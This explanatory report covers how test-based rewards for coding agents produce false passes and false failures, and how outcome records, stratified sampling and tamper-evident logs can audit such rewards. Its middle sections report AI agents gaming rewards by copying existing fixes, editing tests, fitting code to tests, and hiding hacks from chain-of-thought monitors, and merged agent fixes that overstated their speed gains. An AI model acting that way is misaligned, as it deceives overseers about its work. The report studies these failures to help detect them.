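In coding, a false pass is a wrong change that passes the tests, and a *false failure* is a correct change that the tests reject. Researchers usually call them false positives and false negatives.

False failures often occur because the people who wrote the tests knew details that the issue left out. The Qwen Team found a task described only as "do-while loop" whose tests also required several other features. Another test expected a message with a misspelled word, so a correct program could fail by spelling the word properly.

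Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of 2,438 training tasks, to measure how common such errors are. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared each check in the tests with the issue. If either model flagged a check as possibly rejecting a correct repair, the models wrote alternative repairs that followed the issue and ran the tests on them. The researchers counted a flagged check as an error only if the tests rejected one of these repairs and the model that wrote it judged it reasonable.

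Of the 2,001 tasks whose checks the models judged, 55% had a test that rejected correct repairs. This flaw was concentrated in tasks that seemed hard. In a training set of 512 tasks, it affected 74% of those the model never solved before training and 20% of those it sometimes solved. In one case, adding one missing sentence to the issue raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

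One task asked for a warning about an outdated form of input without specifying the wording, but the hidden test required the original developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the sentence, and four others failed only this test. By the formula above, those two got +0.75 and the four got −0.25, so training rewarded matching the wording more than making the repair.

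The researchers then removed the faulty checks where they could and regraded attempts that had earned no reward on the flawed tasks. Of 3,613 such attempts, 706 (19.5%) now passed. This is a lower bound on how many would pass with every faulty check removed, because the researchers couldn't automatically remove 104 of the 221 checks. On 20 tasks where they could remove all of them, 30% of the attempts passed. Some of the newly passing attempts may still be wrong, since the remaining tests can miss errors.

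False passes were also common. Of 1,854 different passing changes to tasks that had survived the audit, 26.1% counted as wrong because both models judged them incorrect and a program written to expose the fault confirmed it. Both models judged only 36.6% correct, and the rest remained undetermined. The method could confirm a fault only when a change broke something that had worked before, so it missed incomplete repairs. It may also have counted some good changes as wrong. When two of the authors independently reviewed 15 of the supposed false passes, one judged 10 incorrect and the other 12.

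Audits that rely on AI models can miss weak tests too. In OpenAI's *Separating Signal from Noise*, a review of a coding benchmark, human reviewers reported tests with too little coverage in 9.4% of the benchmark, while a process that used AI agents reported them in 4.1%.

The researchers audited the training tasks, removing most of those whose tests rejected correct repairs and fixing the rest by adding the missing requirement to the issue. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on unaudited tasks of similar difficulty. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved, a common shortcut, did not produce this gain. New tests that caught a quarter of the false passes made no detectable difference to benchmark scores. However, the benchmarks' own tests accept false passes, so the scores could not be used to tell whether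 the agent was writing fewer of them.

### Weak tests and deliberate exploitation

A weak test can accept code that contains an honest mistake. Exploitation means earning the reward by avoiding the task, for example by copying the published fix or changing the tests. The submitted code may look the same as an honest solution, so detecting exploitation requires a record of what the agent did.

The Qwen Team used an automated reviewer to look for seven kinds of behaviour in such records. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system developed largely at Huawei and reports three similar behaviours that occurred before the team added defences.

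| Behaviour | Frequency, Qwen Team | Attempts with this behaviour that passed, Qwen Team | Frequency, Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to particular tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | – |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% | 4.6–20.5% |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% | – |
| Changing the testing set-up | 8.3% | 41.5% | – |
| Looking up the repair in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% | – |
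| Retrieving the repair itself | 4.3% | 72.3% | 1.9% |
| Changing tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% | 2.4–19.4% |

The Qwen Team's overall pass rate was 60.0%, and only the two behaviours that involved finding the existing fix were associated with a higher rate. The team had already hidden later project history and cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it, which probably made some of the other shortcuts useless. Agents may also have tried those shortcuts mainly when they were stuck.

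These frequencies can include legitimate work, so they are not rates of cheating. Programmers ordinarily consult a project's history, and one of the Qwen Team's examples of changing tests is an agent that created a separate file to check its own repair. Some false passes also involve no misbehaviour. In about 2.5% of the tasks Du and colleagues inspected, the grader itself applied the known repair by mistake, so the reward no longer depended on the agent's work.

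The Qwen Team then trained a model with a monitor that examined each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts. The table shows averages over three benchmarks.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without triggering the monitor | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed but triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The agent trained without the monitor passed more tests, but it did much worse than the agent trained with the monitor when passes that triggered the monitor are counted as failures. The true improvement from training with the monitor may be smaller than the table suggests, because the team used the same monitor in training and to count exploits. An agent trained this way could learn shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise. The team regularly inspected new attempts and added the shortcuts it found to the monitor, which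 reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### What maintainers thought of code that passed

Outsiders seldom see a company's training records, but they can see in public repositories whether maintainers merged an agent's change and whether anyone later reverted (removed) or repaired it. Researchers can follow each change directly through the repository's history, so they don't have to match names and birth dates, as ProPublica had to with court records.

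For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The changes were written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repair tasks with automated tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change or ask for revisions. If they wanted revisions, they said whether the main problem was that the change didn't work, broke other code, or was of poor quality.

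Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR reports agents' results as a percentage of that baseline, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

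This comparison resembles the calibration test described at the start, with human and AI authors as the two groups. All the changes had the same score, a pass, but maintainers accepted fewer of the AI-written ones. The comparison somewhat favours the human authors, because their changes were final versions that included any revisions reviewers had requested.

The number of false passes among the rejected changes depends on the intended outcome. Untidy code that works is a success if a company only wants the bug repaired, but it is a failure that the tests did not detect if the company wants code that a project can adopt and maintain.

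### Speed improvements that did not appear

A merge does not prove that a change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined changes that coding agents had proposed to make software faster or less wasteful. The researchers started with 71,677 pull requests by six agents in repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars, a measure of popularity. Using a text filter, then AI models, then manual review, they narrowed these to 1,262 performance fixes in 582 repositories. Maintainers had merged 57% of the fixes that had received a decision.

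The researchers chose 30 merged fixes that included changes to tests, then compared the old and new code in repeated runs at three workload sizes. At the main workload size:

- 18 fixes delivered their improvement;
- 3 improved performance by less than they had claimed;
- 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower.

The tests that came with the fixes did little to distinguish these groups. For 17 of the 28 fixes whose tests could run on the old code, all the tests passed on that code too, so they would pass whether or not the fix worked. For example, one test required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds, but the old code took only about 0.04 milliseconds. The function could have become more than 2,000 times slower and still passed.

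Step 3 of the training procedure would exclude tasks like these, because it requires the tests to fail on the old code. It would not exclude tasks whose tests failed on the old code for a reason other than speed. Only 2 of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code because of its performance.

The researchers also generated tests for inputs that the original tests had not covered, and found that 14 of the 30 fixes changed the software's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. In ten of these, the new code failed or gave a different result on normal inputs that the old code had handled. One fix introduced a faster search that missed entries added in descending order, a fault that the project later repaired. Later repairs like this one are useful outcome data, but they reveal only faults that somebody notices.

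The researchers chose fixes that were easy to run. This favoured small changes whose gains easily disappear, so the share that failed to deliver may be higher than among merged fixes in general. The pull requests date from October 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may do better. The study also does not show that test-based rewards caused the faults, since it examined finished products and not their training.

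Public code also partly addresses the selective labels problem, because researchers can run changes that maintainers rejected. Qi and colleagues tested the claims of 23 rejected fixes and reproduced 6 of them. One of those fixes cut chart redraws by a factor of 37. They warn against comparing this result with the one for merged fixes, because they selected and measured the two groups differently.

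### Twice as many changes but few more releases

Larger studies track output and reversals without running the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in the first four months of 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The 246 developers active in both periods increased their output by a similar factor, so new staff don't explain the rise.

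The share of changes that developers later reverted barely changed. It fell by an estimated 0.4 percentage points after a developer adopted AI and rose by an estimated 0.3 points after the order to double output. But if output doubles and this share stays the same, the number of reverted changes also doubles. Reviews took roughly 10% longer after AI adoption.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub users to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Autonomous agents and the earlier tools together raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%. According to MIT Sloan, the same developers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the versions that reach users. The paper also found a moderate rise in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no rise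 in total usage.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different stages of the work. The company study measures how many changes were made and whether they lasted, but not how much of the extra work reached customers or whether they found it useful. With 180% more commits and 30% more releases, the average release contains about 2.2 times as many commits as before, and all of those commits could be sound.

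Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still have to do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A standard formula with this elasticity and, for illustration, equal weights is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work done with AI and H is human work, both starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output grows by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise output by no more than 26%. Slow growth in releases therefore doesn't show that the additional code is bad, just as a steady revert rate does not show that it is good.

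### What merge decisions miss

Reviewers often decide partly out of habit. In the study by Qi and colleagues, maintainers accepted 33% of fixes in repositories that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests, and 84% in those that had merged over 90%. Accepted and rejected fixes did not differ reliably in the kind of problem, the presence of tests or the reported measurements, though accepted fixes tended to delete a larger share of the lines they changed.

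Whether a change gets merged can depend more on who proposes it than on what it does. In the crewAI project, the coding agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated information. An automated review appeared two minutes later, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the request after eight days. Four weeks later a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, got a colleague's approval, and merged the change within 14 minutes.

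Merge rates also depend on who has permission to merge. In five repositories that Qi and colleagues studied closely, 80% of human pull requests were merged, compared with 41% of agents'. Much of the gap arose because people could merge their own work without approval. Among requests that someone else had approved, the rates were 96% and 95%.

Some merged changes receive no human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories at 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use had a formal review by a person other than the author. The rate for those with AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. By June 2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. This makes a steady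 revert rate less reassuring, because people are less likely to revert faults they have not looked for.

Security faults are especially easy to miss, because software with a weakness can work normally until somebody attacks it. One of the merged fixes that Qi and colleagues tested changed how a program decided what users had permission to do. Another affected a limit on how often clients could send requests, and let through a client it should have blocked when more than 1,024 clients were active. The original tests covered neither case. Finding such faults requires tests that try to break the software, or reports of later attacks.

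Maintenance problems also appear late. The Qwen Team notes that a bug fix can pass tests whether it removes the cause of the bug or only hides it. Hiding the bug may make the next repair harder, but the merge record would look the same in both cases. Qi and colleagues cite a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, which found that a merge reveals little about the quality of the code afterwards.

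### Learning from engineers' replies

Companies that run coding agents can also get outcome data from what users say after seeing the result. The Qwen Team collected conversations between a coding assistant and senior engineers at its own company during their daily work. An AI model labelled each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. It also judged whether each criticism was fair, since an engineer might blame the assistant for following instructions correctly.

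After the opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. Satisfied engineers usually just moved on to their next request. Faulty execution accounted for 56.6% of the complaints and misunderstood requests for 21.1%.

The team then trained a model to favour behaviour that had earned approval and avoid behaviour that had drawn complaints. It solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 54.2% for a model trained on the conversations without the labels. On an internal benchmark of software tasks, the figures were 28.1% and 14.8%.

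Training on engineers' replies carries some of the same risk as training on ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, because an agent may learn to please engineers without helping them. The team decided not to train a separate model to predict engineers' approval because they expected the agent to learn to exploit that model's mistakes. The benchmark gains show that the replies contained useful information, but they don't show that the agent helped engineers more.

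A company could also use the replies to check its test-based reward. If it ran automated tests on the same work, it could count how often a change passed but an engineer then rejected it for good reason. Outsiders cannot count these cases from public repositories, which record the proposed change and its review but usually not the private conversation in which an engineer turned down earlier versions.

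## The records and tests needed to check an AI agent's reward

Checking an AI agent's reward requires records that link the reward for each task to what happened afterwards. Researchers found the flaw in the US health risk score this way, by linking each patient's score to that patient's later health. Anyone can use public repositories to follow a coding agent's work after it has passed its tests. Agents that handle payments, bookings or complaints leave no public history, so outsiders can check their rewards only if someone keeps suitable records.

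A hypothetical agent cancels unwanted subscriptions for a bank's customers. The bank wants the charges to stop. The agent's developer trained it with an AI judge that reads the agent's messages and scores how clearly they confirm a cancellation, from 0 to 1. A task passes if it scores 0.5 or more. A task that passes is a false pass if the merchant charges the customer again.

### What to record

The minimum record has six items for each task, plus a written statement that covers all of them.

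| Item | In the example | Error that stays hidden without it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the intended outcome and the reward | Charges should stop; the judge looks for a confirmation | A mismatch that a reader could spot from the definitions, like the five-year cap in the UK liver score |
| Request | "Cancel my gym membership" | Completing a different task from the one the customer wanted |
| Model version | The model and instructions in use that day | A fault that came with one update and barely moves the overall average |
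| Actions | Forms sent, pages opened, messages written | Success by unacceptable means, such as blocking the customer's bank card |
| Reward or internal score | The judge's score | A wrong reward, which looks the same as an agent that is bad at earning the right one |
| Case identifier | A random code that the bank can match to the account | False passes, because totals show how many customers paid again but not whether their tasks had passed |
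| Later outcome from a source the developer does not control | The bank's record of charges over the next 60 days | Any failure that the judge and the developer both overlook |

The developer could instead mark a task as resolved when the customer stops writing, but some customers will have given up. Payment records don't depend on the judge, so the developer can use them to find its mistakes.

Developers who calculate rewards only during training can still apply the same reward to stored tasks later if they have kept the judge and its exact instructions. When the reward combines several signals, as in ChatGPT's April 2025 update, the record should include each signal separately, because the total doesn't show which one favoured a bad answer. The written statement of purpose should predate the audit, so that nobody can change it to fit the results.

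### Making the record usable

A long log may still leave an auditor unable to establish what an agent did. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions for a sound audit, each tied to a question the auditor must answer:

- **Action recoverability: what happened?** A log may show that an agent called a database but omit the query and the data that came back.
- **Lifecycle coverage: in what context?** An agent sends an email after a safety check blocked an earlier draft and a person approved the second. Without those steps, the auditor can't tell an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the check.
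- **Policy checkability: did the agent follow the rules?** The log must contain every fact that a rule depends on.
- **Responsibility attribution: who was responsible?** The answer may be a chain running from the user through several agents and tools to an outside service.
- **Evidence integrity: can the auditor trust the record?** Someone may have changed it afterwards.

The paper proves, for the third condition, that if a rule depends on a fact that none of the relevant log entries contain, the auditor can't decide whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries there are. Suppose the bank requires the customer's approval before the agent contacts a merchant. If the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell whether the agent complied. The same reasoning applies to rewards. If the log doesn't record outcomes, the auditor can't identify a false pass from any number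 of logged passes.

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of log integrity. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry without detection. The second level is an append-only log, which prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. The third is a hash-chained log, which adds to each entry a short code calculated from the entries before it, so a later change breaks the chain. At the highest level, a digital signature lets an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the system wrote it.

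None of the existing approaches the paper surveyed met all five conditions, and only two protected records against undetected changes. Speed is not a good reason to omit these protections, because checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds in the researchers' tests. That figure excludes storage and the much greater effort of finding out what happened later.

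The five conditions are about whether an agent followed its rules, so a record could meet all of them without including a reward or a later outcome. An agent can follow every rule and still learn to write convincing confirmations of cancellations that never took effect.

### How to sample and check outcomes

Nobody needs to trace every task. An auditor can estimate the *false pass rate*, the share of passes in which the agent did not achieve the intended outcome, from a random sample:

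1. Write down what counts as success and how long to wait for it.
2. Sort completed tasks into strata, meaning groups with similar rewards, and include tasks that failed.
3. Choose tasks at random within each stratum.
4. Have people who can't see the rewards determine the outcomes.
5. Weight each stratum by its share of all passes to estimate the false pass rate.
6. Compare customer groups, task types and model versions at similar rewards.
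7. Check whether outcomes improve as the reward rises.

The table applies this to 10,000 invented cancellation tasks.

| Judge's score | Tasks | Tasks checked | Customers charged again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 (pass) | 6,000 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 (pass) | 2,000 | 100 | 8 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 (pass) | 1,000 | 100 | 14 |
| Below 0.5 (fail) | 1,000 | 100 | 70 |

The false pass rate is (6,000 × 25% + 2,000 × 8% + 1,000 × 14%) / 9,000 = 20%. Dividing the 47 false passes in the sample by the 300 passes checked would give only 16%, because the top stratum contains two-thirds of all passes but only one-third of the checks.

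The top stratum also has about three times the failure rate of the one below it. The gap is 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 27, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The agent may have learned phrases that the judge scores highly. If so, further training would push it towards the tasks in which the reward is least reliable. An auditor who calculated only the overall failure rate would miss this difference.

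The bottom row matters too, because it suggests that about 300 of the 1,000 tasks recorded as failed had succeeded. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows what can go wrong when an auditor checks only the cases that an automated label has picked out. A language model had labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. Nearly all the postings it labelled remote were remote, so an auditor who checked only those would have judged the label excellent. But the model missed 55% of remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. As a result, the pay gap between remote and other jobs appeared nearly 40% smaller than it was. Labelling more postings the same way would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

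Farahat also tested whether seeing the outcome under study affects the person checking. The reader's decisions about which jobs were remote tracked pay about three times as steeply when salaries were visible as when they were hidden, a difference that was suggestive but not conclusive. Hiding information can also remove useful evidence. In 6% to 12% of postings, deleting whole sentences that mentioned pay also removed the evidence of remote work. Payment records avoid this problem because they never contain the judge's score. If people must judge success from a transcript, an auditor can hide the reward, have two readers apply a written rule, and measure how often they disagree.

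### How many cases to check

For a simple random sample of n passes with a false pass rate p, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

With p = 20% and n = 400, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the auditor could report a rate of about 16% to 24%. With 36 cases, the margin would be 13 points. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training runs that went wrong, describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500.

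Comparing two groups takes more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

in each group. For 15% and 25%, this comes to 247, or roughly 250. Halving the difference would require about four times as many.

Such a difference between model versions could reverse the apparent result of an update. Suppose an old version passes 85% of tasks and 15% of those passes are false, while a new version passes 92% and 25% of those passes are false. The share of tasks that pass and really succeed falls from 72% to 69%, even though the pass rate rises. A sample of 250 passes per version would probably detect the rise in false passes, but confirming the three-point fall in real successes would take a much larger sample. Verma reports a more extreme case during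 training, in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the sample contains ten tasks from each customer, and outcomes for the same customer have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 400 cases to about 210. An auditor who compares 20 task types at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm, so a surprising result needs to be checked on a fresh sample before anyone acts on it.

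Ruling out a rare harm takes many random checks. If an auditor finds no harm in n random cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 5%. Finding no harm in 300 cases is compatible with a rate of 1%, or 10,000 harmful tasks in every million. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases with no harm. For rare but serious harms, customers' complaints and deliberate searches for the most dangerous actions are more practical than random checks, although they can't be used to estimate the rate.

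### Why more scores do not help

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that even unlimited automated scores can fail to replace costly checks. They consider a manager who wants to pick the best of several customer service systems and has an AI judge score their transcripts. The judge's average score for system k is the system's true quality plus an error b_k, which can differ between systems. For example, a judge may give long replies higher scores whether or not they are correct.

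Suppose system A has a true quality of 0.80 and the judge scores it accurately. System B has a true quality of 0.70, but its long replies add 0.15 to its score, so the judge prefers B by 0.85 to 0.80. The manager might doubt this result after ten transcripts but would be almost certain of it after a million, even though A is better.

Human checks can correct the judge, but only if the auditor accounts for how they chose the cases. Managers often send reviewers the cases that look doubtful. In an invented set of 2,000 tasks, the judge is unsure about 200, of which 40% are failures. Of the other 1,800, 10% are failures, so the overall rate is 13%. An auditor checks half of the doubtful tasks and one in 20 of the rest:

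- Among the 100 doubtful tasks checked, 40 are failures. Each counts twice, making 80.
- Among the 90 other tasks checked, 9 are failures. Each counts 20 times, making 180.

The weighted total is 260 out of 2,000, or 13%, as it should be. Without weights, the auditor would report 49 failures in 190 checks, or 26%. Ao and colleagues use the same principle to correct the judge's scores. Their estimate of a system's quality is the average over all cases of

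F + (a / π)(Y − F)

where F is the judge's score, Y is the verified outcome, π is the chance that the auditor checks the case, and a is 1 for a checked case and 0 otherwise. Every case must have some chance of selection.

The method also directs checks to where the judge is least reliable. In simulations, this cut total costs by 48% to 50% compared with spreading checks evenly. In an experiment on sorting customer support tickets, the method chose the best system in all 40 trials and cut the cost of human checks by about 90%.

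*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) adds that an auditor should consider how much each error matters. Its main case is wildlife records from Kenya, which companies use to calculate payments for conservation. Mistaking cattle for a lion can add a rare species to a site's records, while confusing two common animals may change little. The submitted labels gave the site a diversity score of 8.16, which was 65% higher than the 4.94 it received after expert checks.

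The researchers sample each stratum roughly in proportion to its remaining size multiplied by the uncertainty about its contribution to the final score. Suppose 8,000 of the bank's passes involved web forms, with an expected false pass rate of 5%, and 1,000 involved phone calls, with an expected rate of 50%. The standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.5, so phone calls would get about 22% of the checks despite making up 11% of the passes. If each false pass by phone cost customers ten times as much and the auditor wanted to estimate the total cost, phone calls would get about 74% of the checks.

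On 33,403 wildlife labels, this approach needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the error rate within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an existing method with a similar guarantee. Both methods let the auditor stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. The saving is smaller against a standard approximation, which needed 1,481 checks, but that method doesn't allow for stopping early, and the researchers gave it the true variance, which an auditor wouldn't know.

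### Situations missing from the logs

Sampling from past tasks can't show how an agent behaves in situations it has never encountered. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call these gaps audit blind spots. They arise when an auditor uses one system's logs to judge another, such as an updated version that acts differently. If the old system never entered a situation, collecting more of its logs won't show how the new one performs there.

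Li and colleagues fill the gaps with *probes*, which are trials that steer towards situations the new system will often meet but the logs seldom cover. They measure the mismatch as

Ψ = Σ d² / q

where the sum covers every combination of situation and action, d is how often the new system will encounter it, and q is its share of the available data. A perfect match gives Ψ = 1, and an upper bound on the squared error of the estimate is proportional to Ψ divided by the number of recorded runs.

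As a simplified example, suppose the updated bank agent will handle 10% of cancellations by phone, but only 0.1% of the logged cancellations used the phone. Then Ψ = 0.9² / 0.999 + 0.1² / 0.001 = 10.8. If phone probes make up 5% of the combined data, phone calls rise to about 5.1% of it, and Ψ falls to 1.05. Adding these probes is therefore about as useful as collecting ten times as much ordinary data.

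The researchers' method gave better estimates than logs alone in two simulated environments and in a study using driving records from Waymo, the self-driving car company. But it measures performance by whatever score the records contain, so to test a reward, an auditor also has to record the intended outcome of each probe. In the bank example, that means opening real subscriptions, asking the agent to cancel them and waiting to see whether another charge appears.

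### Why written reasoning can't replace outcomes

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they act. This often helps auditors, who can read the reasoning without waiting for outcomes. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, a model that read another model's reasoning during coding tasks detected reward hacking much better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) reports that such models have little control over what they write in their reasoning, which makes concealment harder.

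Training can weaken this evidence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

- Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common over the course of training.
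- Terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning.
- The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming rarer. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because it also examined the solutions. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the use of such terms stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so these figures are weak evidence of how often released Gemini models hide shortcuts.

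*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several incidents in which Anthropic made the same mistake as Google. Redwood warns that misleading reasoning can make deliberate misbehaviour look like an accident. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on written reasoning.

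A model's reasoning can be uninformative even when nobody penalises it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) examines what a wrong reward does by itself. Across three models and three tasks, they trained one copy of each model on a reward that matched the request and another on a reward that conflicted with it. In one task, the request set a word limit but the misspecified reward required a longer answer. In another, the model had to compare two answers that people had liked equally, but the misspecified reward was higher if it preferred the one from Gemini. In the coding task, the misspecified reward went to programs that passed some of the tests and failed others.

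Models trained on the misspecified rewards hacked them in 87% of attempts on average, compared with 5% for the control models. A monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged only 18% of the attempts that involved hacking. In the word-limit task, the models mostly reasoned about how to stay within the limit, but their answers could be three times too long. These rewards contradicted the requests more obviously than most accidental errors would, so the 18% figure may not hold for subtler faults. Still, a model can learn to satisfy a reward without ever mentioning it in its reasoning.

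Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had a language model infer what earned a high reward from a selection of high- and low-reward attempts, then added its description to the input during training. Average detection scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and one model's reasoning now included a statement that it needed to produce a buggy solution. The remedy requires saved attempts and their rewards, which is another reason to include both in the record.

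Models can give misleading reasoning even on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that models sometimes answered yes both to whether X is bigger than Y and to whether Y is bigger than X, with a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions was as high as 13% in production models, but 0.04% in Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched on. Written reasoning is therefore a good way to choose tasks for closer inspection, but the false pass rate has to be measured from outcomes.

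### Late outcomes and shared work

The bank learns within two months whether the charges stopped. The effects of financial or medical advice may take years to appear, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The results can still be useful if the new model learned from the same reward. In the meantime, an auditor can report the outcomes known so far, as long as the list of sampled cases stays fixed. Ao and colleagues show that their method remains valid when human checks arrive late. Delays don't raise its cost, and they postpone the decision by no more than the longest delay.

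Outcomes that never arrive are a more serious problem. Suppose an auditor samples 400 passes and obtains outcomes for 300, of which 60 are failures. Ignoring the other 100 gives a false-pass rate of 20%. The true rate would be 15% if all the missing cases were successes and 40% if all were failures. Customers who closed their accounts in frustration are likely to be among the missing, so the auditor should report the full range unless there is evidence about who dropped out. An early indicator can substitute for a missing outcome only if it predicted the final outcome in older cases.

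Many tasks also involve several agents. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses outside software to retrieve sensitive data. If the log shows only the final request, the second agent appears solely responsible. Recording the same case identifier at every step would link the steps, but Nian and colleagues consider tracing who caused a result across several agents a largely unsolved problem.

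An auditor can test a reward shared by several agents without working out how much each one contributed. If all the agents earn the same reward for cancelling a subscription and the merchant charges the customer again, the reward is wrong for the whole team. To find out how much one agent contributes, the company could randomly replace it with another version in some tasks and compare the outcomes. Random assignment also separates the agent's effect from what would have happened anyway, since some customers would have cancelled on their own.

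### Privacy and trade secrets

Linked records are sensitive because they combine what people asked an agent to do with their later health, spending or work. Health researchers often deal with this through secure research environments, where they analyse records on a protected system and can't take them away. The same arrangement could work for agents:

1. The developer sends case identifiers and rewards to a trusted third party, and the bank sends the same identifiers with the outcomes.
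2. The third party joins the two files and removes names and account numbers.
3. Researchers write and test their code on synthetic records.
4. The third party runs the code on the real records.
5. Staff check the results before release and withhold figures for groups so small that a reader might identify someone.

Payment records suit this approach better than conversations, which can identify people even without their names. Readers who need the text can work inside the environment and release only their verdicts. Sampling also helps, because an audit of 400 tasks exposes far fewer people than a full copy of the logs. The main disadvantage is that the rule protecting the privacy of small groups can also hide evidence of how a faulty reward treats them, and they may be the groups it treats worst.

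Trade secrets are less of an obstacle than they may appear, because the sampling procedure doesn't require the model's internal workings or the judge's code. Even if the developer withheld the exact rewards and revealed only whether each task passed and which tenth of the scores it fell into, an auditor could estimate the false pass rate and see whether outcomes improve with the reward. To explain an error, the auditor would need more information, including a plain description of what the reward measures. Confidentiality agreements should protect the details without giving the developer a veto over publication.

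### Records shaped by the company under audit

A company that supplies all the data for its own audit can influence the result by leaving out embarrassing tasks, altering scores or giving auditors a better system than its customers use. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only the company's audit interface can't detect this last deception if the company can make that interface meet the required standard. The paper cites research that found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European Parliament elections, and similar inconsistencies in Meta's advertising data. A discrepancy may also have an innocent cause, such as a technical fault.

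The researchers propose comparing the company's data with a second source that the company doesn't control. This source can be imperfect if the auditor knows how often it would disagree with an honest company's data. In a test on a standard dataset about people's incomes, the researchers used gender inferred from names as the second source, with 94.2% accuracy. When they cross-checked 127 of 750 queries, they had a 70% chance of detecting manipulation.

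With an error rate of 5.8%, 127 checks of an honest company produce about 7 mismatches on average, and 13 or more in only about 3% of audits. The auditor can therefore treat 13 or more as a warning. If the company had altered a tenth of the cross-checked answers, the expected number would rise to about 19. Smaller manipulations are harder to distinguish from errors in the second source.

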